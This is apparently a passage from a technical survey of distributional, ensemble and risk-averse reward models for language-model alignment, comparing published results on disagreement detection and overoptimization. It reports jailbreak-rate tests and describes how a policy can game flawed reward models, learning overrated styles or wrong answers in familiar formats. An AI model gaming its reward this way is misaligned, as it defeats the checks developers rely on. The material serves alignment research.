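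Language models that act as judges have the same weakness. With a widely used judging prompt, the judge picked a winner in 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs on which people agreed and in 73.8% of those on which they disagreed. When people disagreed about whether complying with a request or refusing it was right, the judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. It would therefore tend to give lower scores to a model whose developer had deliberately chosen a cautious policy.

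### Detecting disagreement

Zhang and colleagues use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a model detects disagreement. In their test, divided pairs are those with significant preferences on both sides. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5. For example, if a model gives two divided pairs scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two agreed pairs scores of 0.6 and 0.2, the divided pair scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75.

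For a model with single scores, the disagreement score is higher the closer the two responses' scores are. For a model with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $s$, it is

$$\lambda\,(s_a+s_b)-|\mu_a-\mu_b|,$$

with $\lambda$ tuned on 500 other pairs.

They trained two models of the second kind. The first uses the probit loss of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which ignores ties and the strength of a preference. The second learns to predict what share of annotators will give each label. A difference between the two rewards counts as a tie if it is under 0.5, a slight preference from 0.5 to 1.5, and a significant preference above that. These fixed cut-offs also set the scale of the rewards, which comparisons alone don't determine. The revised loss also stops treating the two rewards as independent, and gives their difference the variance $s_a^2+s_b^2-2\rho s_a s_b$, where $\rho$ is the share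 of annotators who marked a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant.

A third distributional model, for HelpSteer2 only, predicts the share of annotators who will give a response each rating from 1 to 5. Its disagreement score is the predicted share of 1s times the predicted share of 5s. A response predicted to get half 1s and half 5s scores 0.25, and one predicted to get only 3s scores zero.

| Model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
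|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 65.1% | – | 0.494 | – |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 63.8% | – | 0.400 | – |
| Bradley-Terry, majority votes | 66.3% | 68.3% | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 67.8% | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, original loss | 53.3% | 57.4% | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, revised loss | 66.4% | 68.4% | 0.615 | 0.582 |
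| Classifier on individual ratings | – | 65.9% | – | 0.648 |

Accuracy here is how often an annotator chose the response with the higher score (or mean). The first four models output single scores, and all four detect disagreement slightly worse than guessing. If the comparison group includes pairs that annotators agreed were ties, those pairs may be the reason, because they got even smaller score gaps than divided pairs in the earlier test. Reversing the rule for Nemotron, so that a large gap counts as a sign of disagreement, would raise its result from 0.400 to 0.600, almost as high as the best distributional result on MultiPref.

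With the original loss, the mean-and-variance model is barely better than chance at picking the preferred response, so its AUROC is hard to interpret. The loss may not be the cause, since Siththaranjan and colleagues' own model was about as accurate as an ordinary reward model on HH-RLHF.

The differences between the distributional models are also uncertain. If 15% of the 500 HelpSteer2 test pairs are sharply divided, as in the full dataset, that is only about 75 pairs, and the standard error of the AUROC is roughly 0.04. The gap between 0.573 and 0.582 is much smaller than that error, but the classifier's 0.648 is still clearly better than guessing.

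### What a detector of this strength can do

An AUROC of 0.648 is still low for most uses. If 150 of 1,000 HelpSteer2 pairs are sharply divided, and disagreement scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, the classifier would have to flag about 250 of the other pairs to catch 75 of the 150. Fewer than one in four flagged pairs would be sharply divided, compared with about one in seven pairs picked at random.

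That is good enough for deciding which pairs to send to extra annotators, where a false alarm adds only a few more ratings, but too weak for deciding automatically which responses a policy should avoid. AUROC also depends only on the order of the disagreement scores. If every standard deviation were doubled and $\lambda$ were halved, the AUROC would stay the same, but the doubled standard deviations would make a variance penalty four times as large.

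Zhang and colleagues tried the classifier on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests on which a language model judges the answers. They ranked its prompts by predicted disagreement and read the top 50. In 21 of these, some models had complied and others had refused, and another 8 were ambiguous requests. The judge favored compliance in all 21. A model had asked the user to clarify in six of the ambiguous cases, and it lost in five of them. Zhang and colleagues propose removing such prompts from general benchmarks. The classifier did find real problems, but they did not count how many of 50 randomly chosen prompts would have the same ones, so its contribution is unclear.

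### Explained variance

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether their models notice a conflict that the researchers had built into the data. They trained on HH-RLHF pairs labelled for helpfulness, on pairs labelled for harmlessness, and on a mixture in which the model could not see which criterion applied. For each model they calculated

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}\big[\hat s(a)^2\big]},$$

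where $\hat\mu(a)$ and $\hat s(a)^2$ are the predicted mean and variance for response $a$. It is the share of the total variation in utility that comes from differences between responses. The rest is spread within each response's distribution, which they attribute to hidden context.

| Training data | Mean and variance | Categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
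| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both kinds of model predict more spread when the objectives conflict, as they should. The absolute values are much less informative, since the estimated share of variation due to hidden context in the same helpfulness data is 11% under one model and 37% under the other.

Comparisons also leave $r^2$ partly undetermined, because they do not fix a zero point for each prompt. Suppose a model's means have a variance of 1 among the responses to each prompt, and its average predicted variance is also 1, so $r^2$ is 0.5. If the model shifts all the means for each prompt by a constant, and these constants have a variance of 3 across prompts, $r^2$ rises to 0.8. The test therefore gives only a rough warning about a whole dataset, and it does not show whether the model predicts the extra variance for the right responses. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' simulation, which used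 numbers as responses, the model did predict high variance for exactly the responses whose value depended on the hidden coin toss, but real text is much harder.

### Predicted ratings beside real ones

The most direct test compares a predicted distribution with the ratings several people gave the same response. Wang and colleagues tested their diffusion model this way on HelpSteer2, where people rated responses from 0 to 4. Helpfulness ratings for the same response differed by at least two points in 43% of cases and included both low and high ratings in 24%.

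The comparison needs a baseline, because a model could match many ratings just by predicting how people rate in general. Wang and colleagues' simplest baseline predicts the overall distribution of ratings in the dataset for every response. They used three measures of distance, and lower is better for all of them. Wasserstein distance is how far probability has to move along the scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Jensen-Shannon divergence and $L_1$ distance don't account for how far apart two ratings are, so predicting 3 when the rating is 4 is as bad as predicting 0.

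| Attribute and measure | Diffusion model | Overall distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Wasserstein | 0.804 | 1.030 |
| Helpfulness, Jensen-Shannon | 0.215 | 0.231 |
| Helpfulness, $L_1$ | 0.907 | 1.012 |
| Correctness, Wasserstein | 0.846 | 1.019 |
| Correctness, Jensen-Shannon | 0.251 | 0.224 |
| Correctness, $L_1$ | 1.006 | 0.994 |

The diffusion model performs best on helpfulness by all three measures. On correctness, it does worse on two of the three than a baseline that doesn't use the response. Its better Wasserstein distance suggests that it gets the general level of the ratings about right but misses their exact pattern.

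An $L_1$ distance of 0.907 means that about 45% of the probability is on the wrong ratings. Some of this error is unavoidable with so few raters. If people are evenly split between two ratings and only three of them answer, even a perfect prediction has an average $L_1$ distance of 0.5. A more informative baseline would take the overall distribution and shift it to each response's predicted mean. Without that baseline, the results do not show whether the model has learned anything about how raters disagree beyond how good each response is.

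Wang and colleagues' second test does concern shape, and counts how often the model's samples fell into separate clusters. For helpfulness, this happened for 37.6% of responses whose human ratings were within one point of each other, 55.5% of those with a wider range, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. The rate rises with disagreement, as it should, but false alarms are frequent. Applied to the whole dataset, these rates imply that people's ratings differ by two points or more for 53% of the responses where the model predicts separate clusters, compared with 43% of all responses. The strong guidance used in sampling distorts the samples, which may partly explain the false alarms.

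### Ensembles that vote like annotators

A set of reward models that rank responses differently can also represent disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls an ensemble *pairwise calibrated* if the weighted share of its members that score one response above another matches the share of people who prefer that response. The members of such an ensemble represent different views among people, whereas members of the ensembles used against overoptimization differ because the data are limited.

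The ensemble can be small. If $k$ annotators' preferences are drawn at random from the population, and a fraction $p$ of the population prefers the first response, the expected squared error is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Twenty-five members are enough to keep the expected squared error to 0.01, regardless of population size. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, so Halpern and colleagues build an approximate one. They fit the first model to the observed vote shares and each later model to the remaining error, readjusting all the weights after each addition.

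The tests used MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries and PersonalLLM, whose ten "annotators" are themselves models. On new prompts from all four datasets, ensembles of two to four members had a lower squared error than the minimum possible for a single model that always picks one side. If people split 60–40, such a model predicts either 100–0 or 0–100, so its squared error is at least $0.4^2=0.16$.

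An ordinary Bradley-Terry model doesn't have to work that way, though, because its scores imply a probability. If that probability is 60%, its error on the pair is zero. The result shows that an ensemble can represent a divided population better than one ranking can, which matters if each member is used to tune its own policy, but not that the ensemble predicts vote shares better than a single well-trained score. The ensemble also doesn't provide a distribution of utility for a response, because it matches only the order of the scores. Many different ensembles fit the same votes, so a member need not correspond to any real group of people.

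### Uncertainty about the reward model

*RewardUQ* compares epistemic uncertainty estimates, assuming that each response has one true reward and that disagreement between annotators is random variation around it. For this reason, it leaves out mean-and-variance models. It also uses no repeated ratings. A method could do well in this comparison and still be unable to tell a divisive response from a bland one.

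Its ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. A prediction counts as confident when the predicted reward ranges for the two responses do not overlap. A Bayesian method that fits one linear layer on top of a frozen language model did best in most settings, but an ensemble of small networks beat it on one training dataset. Both methods did much better when the frozen model had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs than when it was a general-purpose model. Zhang and colleagues started all their models from a general-purpose model, so starting from a preference-trained one might also help detect disagreement. Nobody has yet tested this on their data.

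### Why accuracy benchmarks say little

Most published scores for distributional reward models come from accuracy benchmarks. Dorka's quantile model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, compared with 90.8 for the closest single-score model. The test uses only the mean of each predicted distribution, so replacing each distribution with its mean would not change the score.

Distributional models show no consistent advantage on newer benchmarks either. On RewardBench v2, Wang and colleagues list 73.9 for Lou and colleagues' normal-distribution model, 70.7 for a quantile model and 65.6 for their own diffusion model. ArmoRM, an ordinary model trained on the same ratings as the diffusion model, scored 66.5, and the best single-score model of similar size scored 78.2. Across six benchmark scores, the diffusion model averages 66.2 and ArmoRM 62.3, but more than half of that difference comes from one benchmark.

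Zhang and colleagues' results show that a model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well it detects disagreement. On HelpSteer2, the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes and the revised mean-and-variance model are about equally accurate, at 68.3% and 68.4%, but their AUROCs for detecting disagreement are 0.482 and 0.582. The classifier detects disagreement best but is less accurate than either.

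### Disagreement or inconsistency?

All these tests treat an annotator's answer as that person's preference, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that it often isn't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently when asked again months later. People also form preferences on the spot, influenced by wording and order. They interpret questions differently too. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both may answer consistently, in which case their disagreement is about the instructions.

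Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent annotators in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's harm judgment for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close majorities, so not all of the 18.6% is due to inconsistency. They also found that the inconsistent answers lean in a particular direction, so collecting more of them would not cancel the error.

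Some evidence from MultiPref counts against carelessness as the main explanation. Wang and colleagues report that annotators took opposite sides on overall preference in 46% of pairs but agreed completely on harmlessness in 87%. Careless annotators should disagree about both, although agreement on harmlessness is easy for the many pairs that raise no question of harm. The classifier's AUROC of 0.648 also shows that disagreement depends partly on the text, which it would not if everyone made random mistakes at the same rate. Neither finding rules out that people have no settled opinion on certain kinds of prompts, such as whether the answer to a question about a necklace should be 53 words long or 356.

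The difference matters for risk-averse scoring. Random rating errors that affect all responses equally don't change the ranking. But if people answer at random mainly on unfamiliar or ambiguous prompts, a model will correctly predict more spread in the ratings for those prompts, and penalizing that spread won't protect anyone.

Collecting one rating from each of several people cannot show whether they disagree or are guessing. A 2–2 split could come from four people with firm views, two on each side, or from four people who are guessing. If the same four people judged the same pair of responses again some weeks later, those with firm views would nearly always repeat their answers, while the guessers would do so only about half the time.

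## Tests on fixed sets of responses: does risk-averse scoring choose better answers?

A reward model can predict disagreement poorly and still help to choose a better response, because the choice depends only on which response ranks first. Several groups have tested this on existing responses, without training a policy. They pick a response using an ordinary score, pick again using a risk-averse score, and compare the picks.

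### Harmful answers and conflicting labels

A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a chatbot into giving a harmful answer it would normally refuse. Siththaranjan and colleagues took an existing collection of ChatGPT and Claude responses to jailbreak prompts and kept 187 pairs in which one chatbot had responded safely and the other had not. The *jailbreak rate* of a reward model is the share of pairs in which it scores the harmful response higher. They also measured how often each reward model agreed with human raters about which of two responses to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

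They used their HH-RLHF models, some of which were trained on helpfulness and harmlessness labels together, with nothing to indicate which was which. The risk-averse score was the 1% quantile.

| Reward model and score | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
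| Mean and variance, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution did not help by itself. When scoring responses by their mean predicted reward, both distributional models picked the harmful response more often than the ordinary model, which picked it in 47 of 187 pairs. The categorical model picked it in 60 and the mean-and-variance model in 57. Scoring by a low quantile instead reduced these counts to 25 and 38. Chance could easily explain the mean-and-variance model's 9-pair improvement over the ordinary model, but the categorical model's 22-pair improvement is much harder to explain by chance.

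Both risk-averse versions are about two points less accurate on helpfulness than the ordinary model. The categorical model already had this gap, and scoring by the quantile did not lower its accuracy further. The lower jailbreak rate is still worth this loss. A developer could also reach a jailbreak rate of about 13% by using the harmlessness-only model for 55% of choices and the ordinary combined model for the rest, but helpfulness accuracy would then fall to about 58%.

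Scoring by the quantile helps here because the two labelling aims conflict over harmful requests. A harmful answer tends to win comparisons labelled for helpfulness and lose those labelled for harmlessness, so the model can fit the labels by giving it a wide distribution. In the mean-and-variance model, the 1% quantile is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. A harmful answer whose mean is half a point higher than another answer's therefore loses if its standard deviation is at least 0.22 higher. The aims conflict less over ordinary requests, so the quantile changes fewer of those choices.

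But a refusal also wins on one aim, harmlessness, and loses on the other, helpfulness. A model could therefore fit the same votes by giving the refusal the wider distribution, and the low quantile would then favor the harmful answer. It mostly favored the safe answer on these 187 pairs, but the method does not guarantee this.

The uncertainty in this test is aleatoric, and the researchers knew its source because they had mixed the two aims themselves. A developer who knows the aim behind each label can train separate helpfulness and harmlessness models and combine their scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues intend their method for cases where nobody recorded the aim, for example because annotators read the same instructions differently, but the test includes no such cases. It also measures only how reward models score other chatbots' answers, so a jailbreak rate of 13.4% is not an estimate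 of how often a chatbot tuned on these scores would give harmful answers.

### What human raters thought of the picks

In *DARC*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate the responses that different selection rules picked. To measure how much a response's score depends on its wording, their own method uses a language model to paraphrase each candidate several times and a reward model to score every version. It then combines these scores using the entropic formula at $\beta=1$, which penalizes responses whose scores vary a lot between paraphrases. A stricter variant, DARC-ε, considers all candidates whose entropic score is within 0.25 of the best and picks the one whose score varies least.

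In automated tests, each prompt had 16 candidates from a Llama or Qwen model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Compared with picking the candidate with the highest reward, DARC-ε lowered the average reward by 0.07 to 0.14 points, from between 3.3 and 4.5. It also lowered the variation between paraphrases by 16 to 25%, as expected, because it selects for low variation.

The human ratings are more informative. Five annotators rated each response from 0 to 10 without knowing which rule had picked it.

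| Selection rule | Average rating | Standard deviation between raters | Average rating on the worst 10% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| Highest reward in a random subset | 7.79 | 0.63 | 7.12 |
| Reward minus a penalty for atypical text | 7.82 | 0.61 | 7.15 |
| Entropic score | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 |
| DARC-ε | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |

People liked DARC-ε's picks better on average, although the reward model scored such picks slightly lower. DARC-ε therefore seems to be correcting reward-model errors more than finding a compromise between people with different tastes, since a compromise would be more likely to leave the average unchanged or lower it. A rule that ignores some of the candidates at random, with no measure of risk, also produces nearly half of the improvement.

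Zou and colleagues use variation in reward between paraphrases as a proxy for disagreement between people. The two have a rank correlation of 0.65, or 0.41 after controlling for average reward and length. Some of the mismatches are large. Raters all gave the same score to a correct answer to a riddle about overtaking the runner in second place, but the reward model's scores for the paraphrases had a standard deviation of 3.2. Another response worked through a probability problem but stopped before the final number. Its reward was the same for every paraphrase, while the human ratings had a standard deviation of 1.6. The method therefore directly penalizes instability in the reward model, which is closer to epistemic uncertainty, and penalizes disagreement only indirectly.

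The raters did not disagree much, with a standard deviation of 0.67 on a scale of 0 to 10, but they sometimes disagreed about length. One correct but long explanation of a rule about matrices got ratings from 3 to 8, while the shorter explanation that DARC-ε picked got only 7s and 8s. In the last column of the table, ratings are averaged for each prompt before the worst prompts are selected, so the column does not show whether the least satisfied raters were better off.

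The size of the benefit is uncertain. Zou and colleagues' main results show an average gain of 0.52 points, rising from 0.13 for the fifth of prompts with the least disagreement to 1.04 for the fifth with the most. Their appendix reports a gain of only 0.13 overall and 0.35 for the fifth with the most disagreement, and they do not explain the difference.

The gain in average rating also disappeared with one language model that had been tuned directly on comparisons, using a loss that allows for some wrong labels. Its highest-reward responses already had an average rating of 8.17, compared with 8.15 for the responses DARC-ε chose. Disagreement between raters still fell from 0.69 to 0.58, so in this case the method increased agreement while lowering average quality very slightly.

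Paraphrasing cannot expose every error. A reward model that overrates long answers will overrate all the long paraphrases of an answer by about the same amount, so their scores will vary little. Zou and colleagues therefore also tried replacing half of the paraphrases with rewrites that removed padding, flattery and heavy formatting. On prompts meant to expose such errors, this raised the average rating on the worst tenth from 6.87 to 7.35. Across all prompts, the average rating fell from 8.08 to 7.96.

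### Questions with a correct answer

Disagreement between people matters much less when a question has one correct answer. A penalty can then help only by catching errors in the reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalize responses unlike those a language model usually writes, assuming that the reward model is least reliable on such responses.

They start with the reward model's internal features for a response, $T(x,y)$, and train a second, smaller network $P$ to predict these features. Its training data are ordinary responses from the language model, with no human labels. The network predicts well for responses like those in its training data and badly for unusual ones, so its error can serve as a measure of unfamiliarity:

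$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2.$$

Reinforcement learning researchers have long used the same kind of error with the opposite sign, adding it to the reward as an exploration bonus. Here the error represents only epistemic uncertainty.

Yu and colleagues tested the penalty with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, drawing up to 512 responses per question. They trained the network $P$ only on responses to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard contains other kinds of reasoning tasks. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512.

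| Score | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

With the ordinary reward, accuracy on GSM8K fell by almost eight points from its peak, a clear case of overoptimization. The penalty reduced the fall to 1.5 points. Peak accuracy was also higher with the penalty, so it did not lower average quality on any of the three datasets.

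On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, however, the best rule was to ignore the reward and pick the most familiar response. The reward model made the choices worse, so a penalty had a lot of room to improve them. It would have less room with a better reward model.

Part of the gain may also come from formatting. The prompt required the final number to follow a particular marker. For one question, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without this format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. For another, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th to first. In mathematics, a familiar layout is a reasonable sign of a usable answer. The same penalty might do more harm in creative writing, where an unusual response can be the best one.

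When Yu and colleagues based the penalty on the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 samples fell from 81.0% to at most 74.9%. Larger versions of $P$ had about half the prediction error of the smaller ones but led to slightly worse picks, apparently because they also predicted the features of unusual responses well. Yu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting with linear rewards and under strong assumptions, the expected advantage over ordinary best-of-n grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n}$.

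Wang and colleagues tried a more conventional penalty with their diffusion model, ranking responses by the mean of the sampled scores minus 0.4 standard deviations. One of their benchmarks, PPE Correctness, has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses labeled correct or incorrect. When the model chose among all 32, the penalty raised accuracy from 57.64% to 57.80%, a net gain of about four prompts. If the penalty changed whether the chosen response was correct for even 20 prompts, a net gain of four could easily be luck. On RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, the gains were 0.24 to 0.38 points.

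The penalty helped in all nine listed settings, but only very slightly, and it did not lower average quality. The settings share a reward model and many prompts, so the nine results are not independent.

Two things may explain why this gain is so much smaller than the one on GSM8K. The diffusion model's accuracy was still rising at 32 responses, so there was little overoptimization to correct. Its spread also mixes disagreement between raters with differences between similar-looking responses, and both can be small when the model scores a wrong answer too highly.

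### Declining to choose

A distribution can also show when two responses are too close to choose between. Wang and colleagues estimate the chance that the second-ranked response is better than the top-ranked one by checking how often its sampled scores are higher. They then discard the 30% of cases in which the choice is most uncertain.

Accuracy on the remaining cases rose by an average of 2.8 points across the five tasks in PPE Correctness. The largest gain was in mathematics, from 50.8% to 57.0%, and the smallest was in programming, from 69.4% to 70.4%. On RMB, accuracy at picking the more helpful of two responses rose from 80.8% to 88.1%.

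These gains are much larger than those from the variance penalty, but they come from discarding difficult cases while the model's choices stay the same. Judging by the figures for the RMB comparison, the model was right in about 64% of the cases it discarded, so rejecting them also loses many correct choices. Rejection makes most sense if a person can review the discarded cases, or if a wrong choice is much worse than no choice.

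An ordinary reward model can also reject cases, making no choice when the two highest scores are close. Predicting a distribution is worth the extra resources only if it identifies errors better than this rule. With either method, a close call isn't necessarily risky, because the two responses may be equally good.

### Responses that no test set contains

All these tests limit how far the choice can move from what a language model normally writes. Best-of-n can multiply a response's probability by at most $n$, because a response must be among the $n$ samples to be selected. If a language model writes a strange response once in a million attempts, best-of-n with 512 samples will select it for at most about one prompt in 2,000. With the 16 candidates in the automated tests of *DARC*, the limit is about one in 60,000.

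Reinforcement learning has no such limit. In the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, a five-point lead at $\beta=0.5$ multiplies a response's weight relative to other responses by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. The strange response could become common, even though it was too rare to appear in any test set.

Training on a risk-averse score also rewards the policy for any response with a high mean and a small measured risk, even when the measure has missed the real risk. With the paraphrase method, the policy could learn a style that the reward model overrates in every wording. With the unfamiliarity penalty, it could learn to give wrong answers in an ordinary layout. Scoring by a low quantile would not stop harmful answers of a kind on which the two labelling aims never conflicted, because the reward model would not have learned to give them a wide distribution.

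A fixed set of responses contains few such cases because nobody optimized those responses against the risk-averse score. To find out whether a penalty still works under optimization, researchers need a way to judge the new responses that optimization produces. One option is a gold reward model like the one Gao and colleagues used, which lets researchers test ensembles under much stronger optimization.

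## Simulations with a known reward: do risk-averse ensembles stop overoptimization?

In 2023, Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' overoptimization experiment with ensembles of proxy reward models. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models built for research. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a public toolkit for simulating human feedback. The policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the one with the higher gold score was labeled as better. In some runs, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of these labels at random to imitate disagreement among annotators.

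All five proxies started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same labels. They differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. Each had 44 million parameters in the main tests and 7 million or 1.3 billion in others. The proxies picked the better of two held-out responses 60 to 75% of the time.

The policy was then optimized against one of four rewards: a single proxy, the mean of the five proxies, the lowest of the five (worst-case optimization), or the mean minus a multiple of the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimization). Best-of-n used up to 12,500 samples per instruction, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats from the initial policy. Reinforcement learning ran for 3,000 steps.

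### Results of the first test

In best-of-n sampling, neither risk-averse rule overoptimized, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. All three ensemble rules ended with higher gold scores than the average single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where zero falls on the gold scale. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is a gain of 75%, but if every score were one point higher, the same rise would be a gain of 21%. Win rates don't depend on the zero point. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, an ensemble's pick had a higher gold score than a single proxy's pick for about 58% of instructions.

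Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the risk-averse rules reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With noisy labels, stopping it with a single proxy required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably.

The result also held with 35% of labels flipped and when training continued for 10,000 steps. Coste and colleagues conclude from the longer run that ensembles remove the need to stop training early. But that run included the KL penalty, so it is weak evidence about what would happen further from the starting model.

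With an ensemble, a developer also doesn't have to guess which proxy is safe. In the best-of-n tests, sampling did not overoptimize the proxy with the highest validation loss, but it did overoptimize some with lower losses. Choosing the proxy with the lowest validation loss would therefore not have avoided overoptimization.

### Averaging or risk aversion?

An ensemble could help simply because the mean of five scores is more accurate than a single score. The table separates this effect from that of the variance penalty, using win rates against single proxies under 25% label noise. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

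| Method and proxy size | Win rate of mean | Win rate with variance penalty | Gain from averaging | Further gain from penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 7.7 | 3.6 |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 22.3 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% | 6.2 | 6.9 |

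In best-of-n sampling, most of the improvement comes from averaging. Even with 44-million-parameter proxies, where the mean overoptimized, it finished less than half a point behind the variance penalty. In reinforcement learning, risk aversion contributes at least as much as averaging, and with the smallest proxies it contributes nearly all of the improvement. Worst-case optimization did about as well as the variance penalty there, with a win rate of 57.9%. The reinforcement learning figures are less certain because they vary by three or four points depending on which single proxy is the opponent.

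The difference between the two methods makes sense because reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n, can make rare responses common, including those that one faulty proxy overrates. With noisy labels, the variance among the five proxies grew about 2.5-fold while the policy trained on their mean, but by only about 20% with the variance penalty. The smaller increase alone doesn't show that the penalty helps, since that policy was trained to avoid variance. Together with the higher gold scores, though, it suggests that the policy trained on the mean was learning to produce responses that some proxies overrated.

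Risk aversion does not always improve on averaging. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) compared the ensemble's mean reward with the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation and found that the two performed about equally well.

Both averaging and variance penalties work only on errors that differ between proxies. Suppose each proxy's error on a response is the sum of a part that all the proxies share, with variance $v_s$, and an independent part of its own, with variance $v_o$. The error of the mean of $K$ proxies then has variance

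$$v_s+\frac{v_o}{K}.$$

If $v_s=v_o=1$, going from one proxy to five lowers the variance from 2 to 1.2, but no number of proxies can lower it below 1. Proxies disagree only because of $v_o$, so a variance penalty cannot detect the shared error $v_s$ either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that with suitable unbiased proxies, the gold reward approaches the best achievable value as the ensemble size $K$ grows, with a shortfall at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$. It also warns that proxies built from the same base model may have correlated errors, which would limit the gain. In Coste and colleagues' tests, four proxies did noticeably better than three, but a fifth added little.

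### Measuring unfamiliarity with one model

Training and storing several large reward models is expensive. AdvPO, the method from Zhang and colleagues in which an adversary chooses one reward function for the whole policy, needs only one. A reward model's last layer multiplies a list of internal features, $e$, by a list of weights to get the score. The comparisons used in training determine those weights well for common features and poorly for rare ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure uncertainty as

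$$U(x,y)=b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1}e},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_i e_i e_i^\top,$$

where the sum runs over all the responses in the training data, $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps $M$ invertible, and $b$ sets the overall size of the uncertainty.

Suppose there are two features, and $M$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A response with one unit of the first, common feature has an uncertainty of $b/10$, while a response with one unit of the second, rare feature has an uncertainty of $b$. The matrix includes the responses that annotators compared but not their choices, so unanimous and evenly split votes would give the same uncertainty, apart from any effect on the features themselves. The method therefore addresses errors in the reward model, not disagreement between people.

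The adversary can change the weights only within a limit, which allows larger changes for rare features. If $g$ is the policy's average features minus those of the reference answers, the worst allowed change lowers the policy's advantage over those answers by $b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}$. Because $g$ is an average, unusual features that cancel out across responses do not add to this reduction, whereas a penalty on each response would still count them.

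Zhang and colleagues tested the uncertainty measure with a 7-billion-parameter policy and proxy and a 13-billion-parameter gold model, on dialogues from HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. They flipped 30% of the labels and set the KL penalty to zero to provoke severe overoptimization. The measure rose as the gap between proxy and gold rewards widened. On TL;DR, the variance of three 3-billion-parameter proxies did not rise steadily with the gap, and using five did not help. This comparison favors the single proxy at equal memory, but it is weak evidence that the measure can identify particular bad responses. The uncertainty and the gap both grew during training, so any other quantity that did the same would also have tracked the gap.

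With ordinary training, the gold reward rose and then fell on both datasets. With AdvPO it stayed high, and the policy remained close to its starting point.

Zhang and colleagues compared AdvPO with ensembles in a second experiment, using reward models trained on human preferences. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, once in each order. If its verdicts differed or it called a tie, three people voted. AdvPO won 43% and lost 30.5% of 200 dialogue comparisons against an uncertainty-weighted ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would occur about one time in 20. On 100 summaries, AdvPO won 77% and lost 20%.

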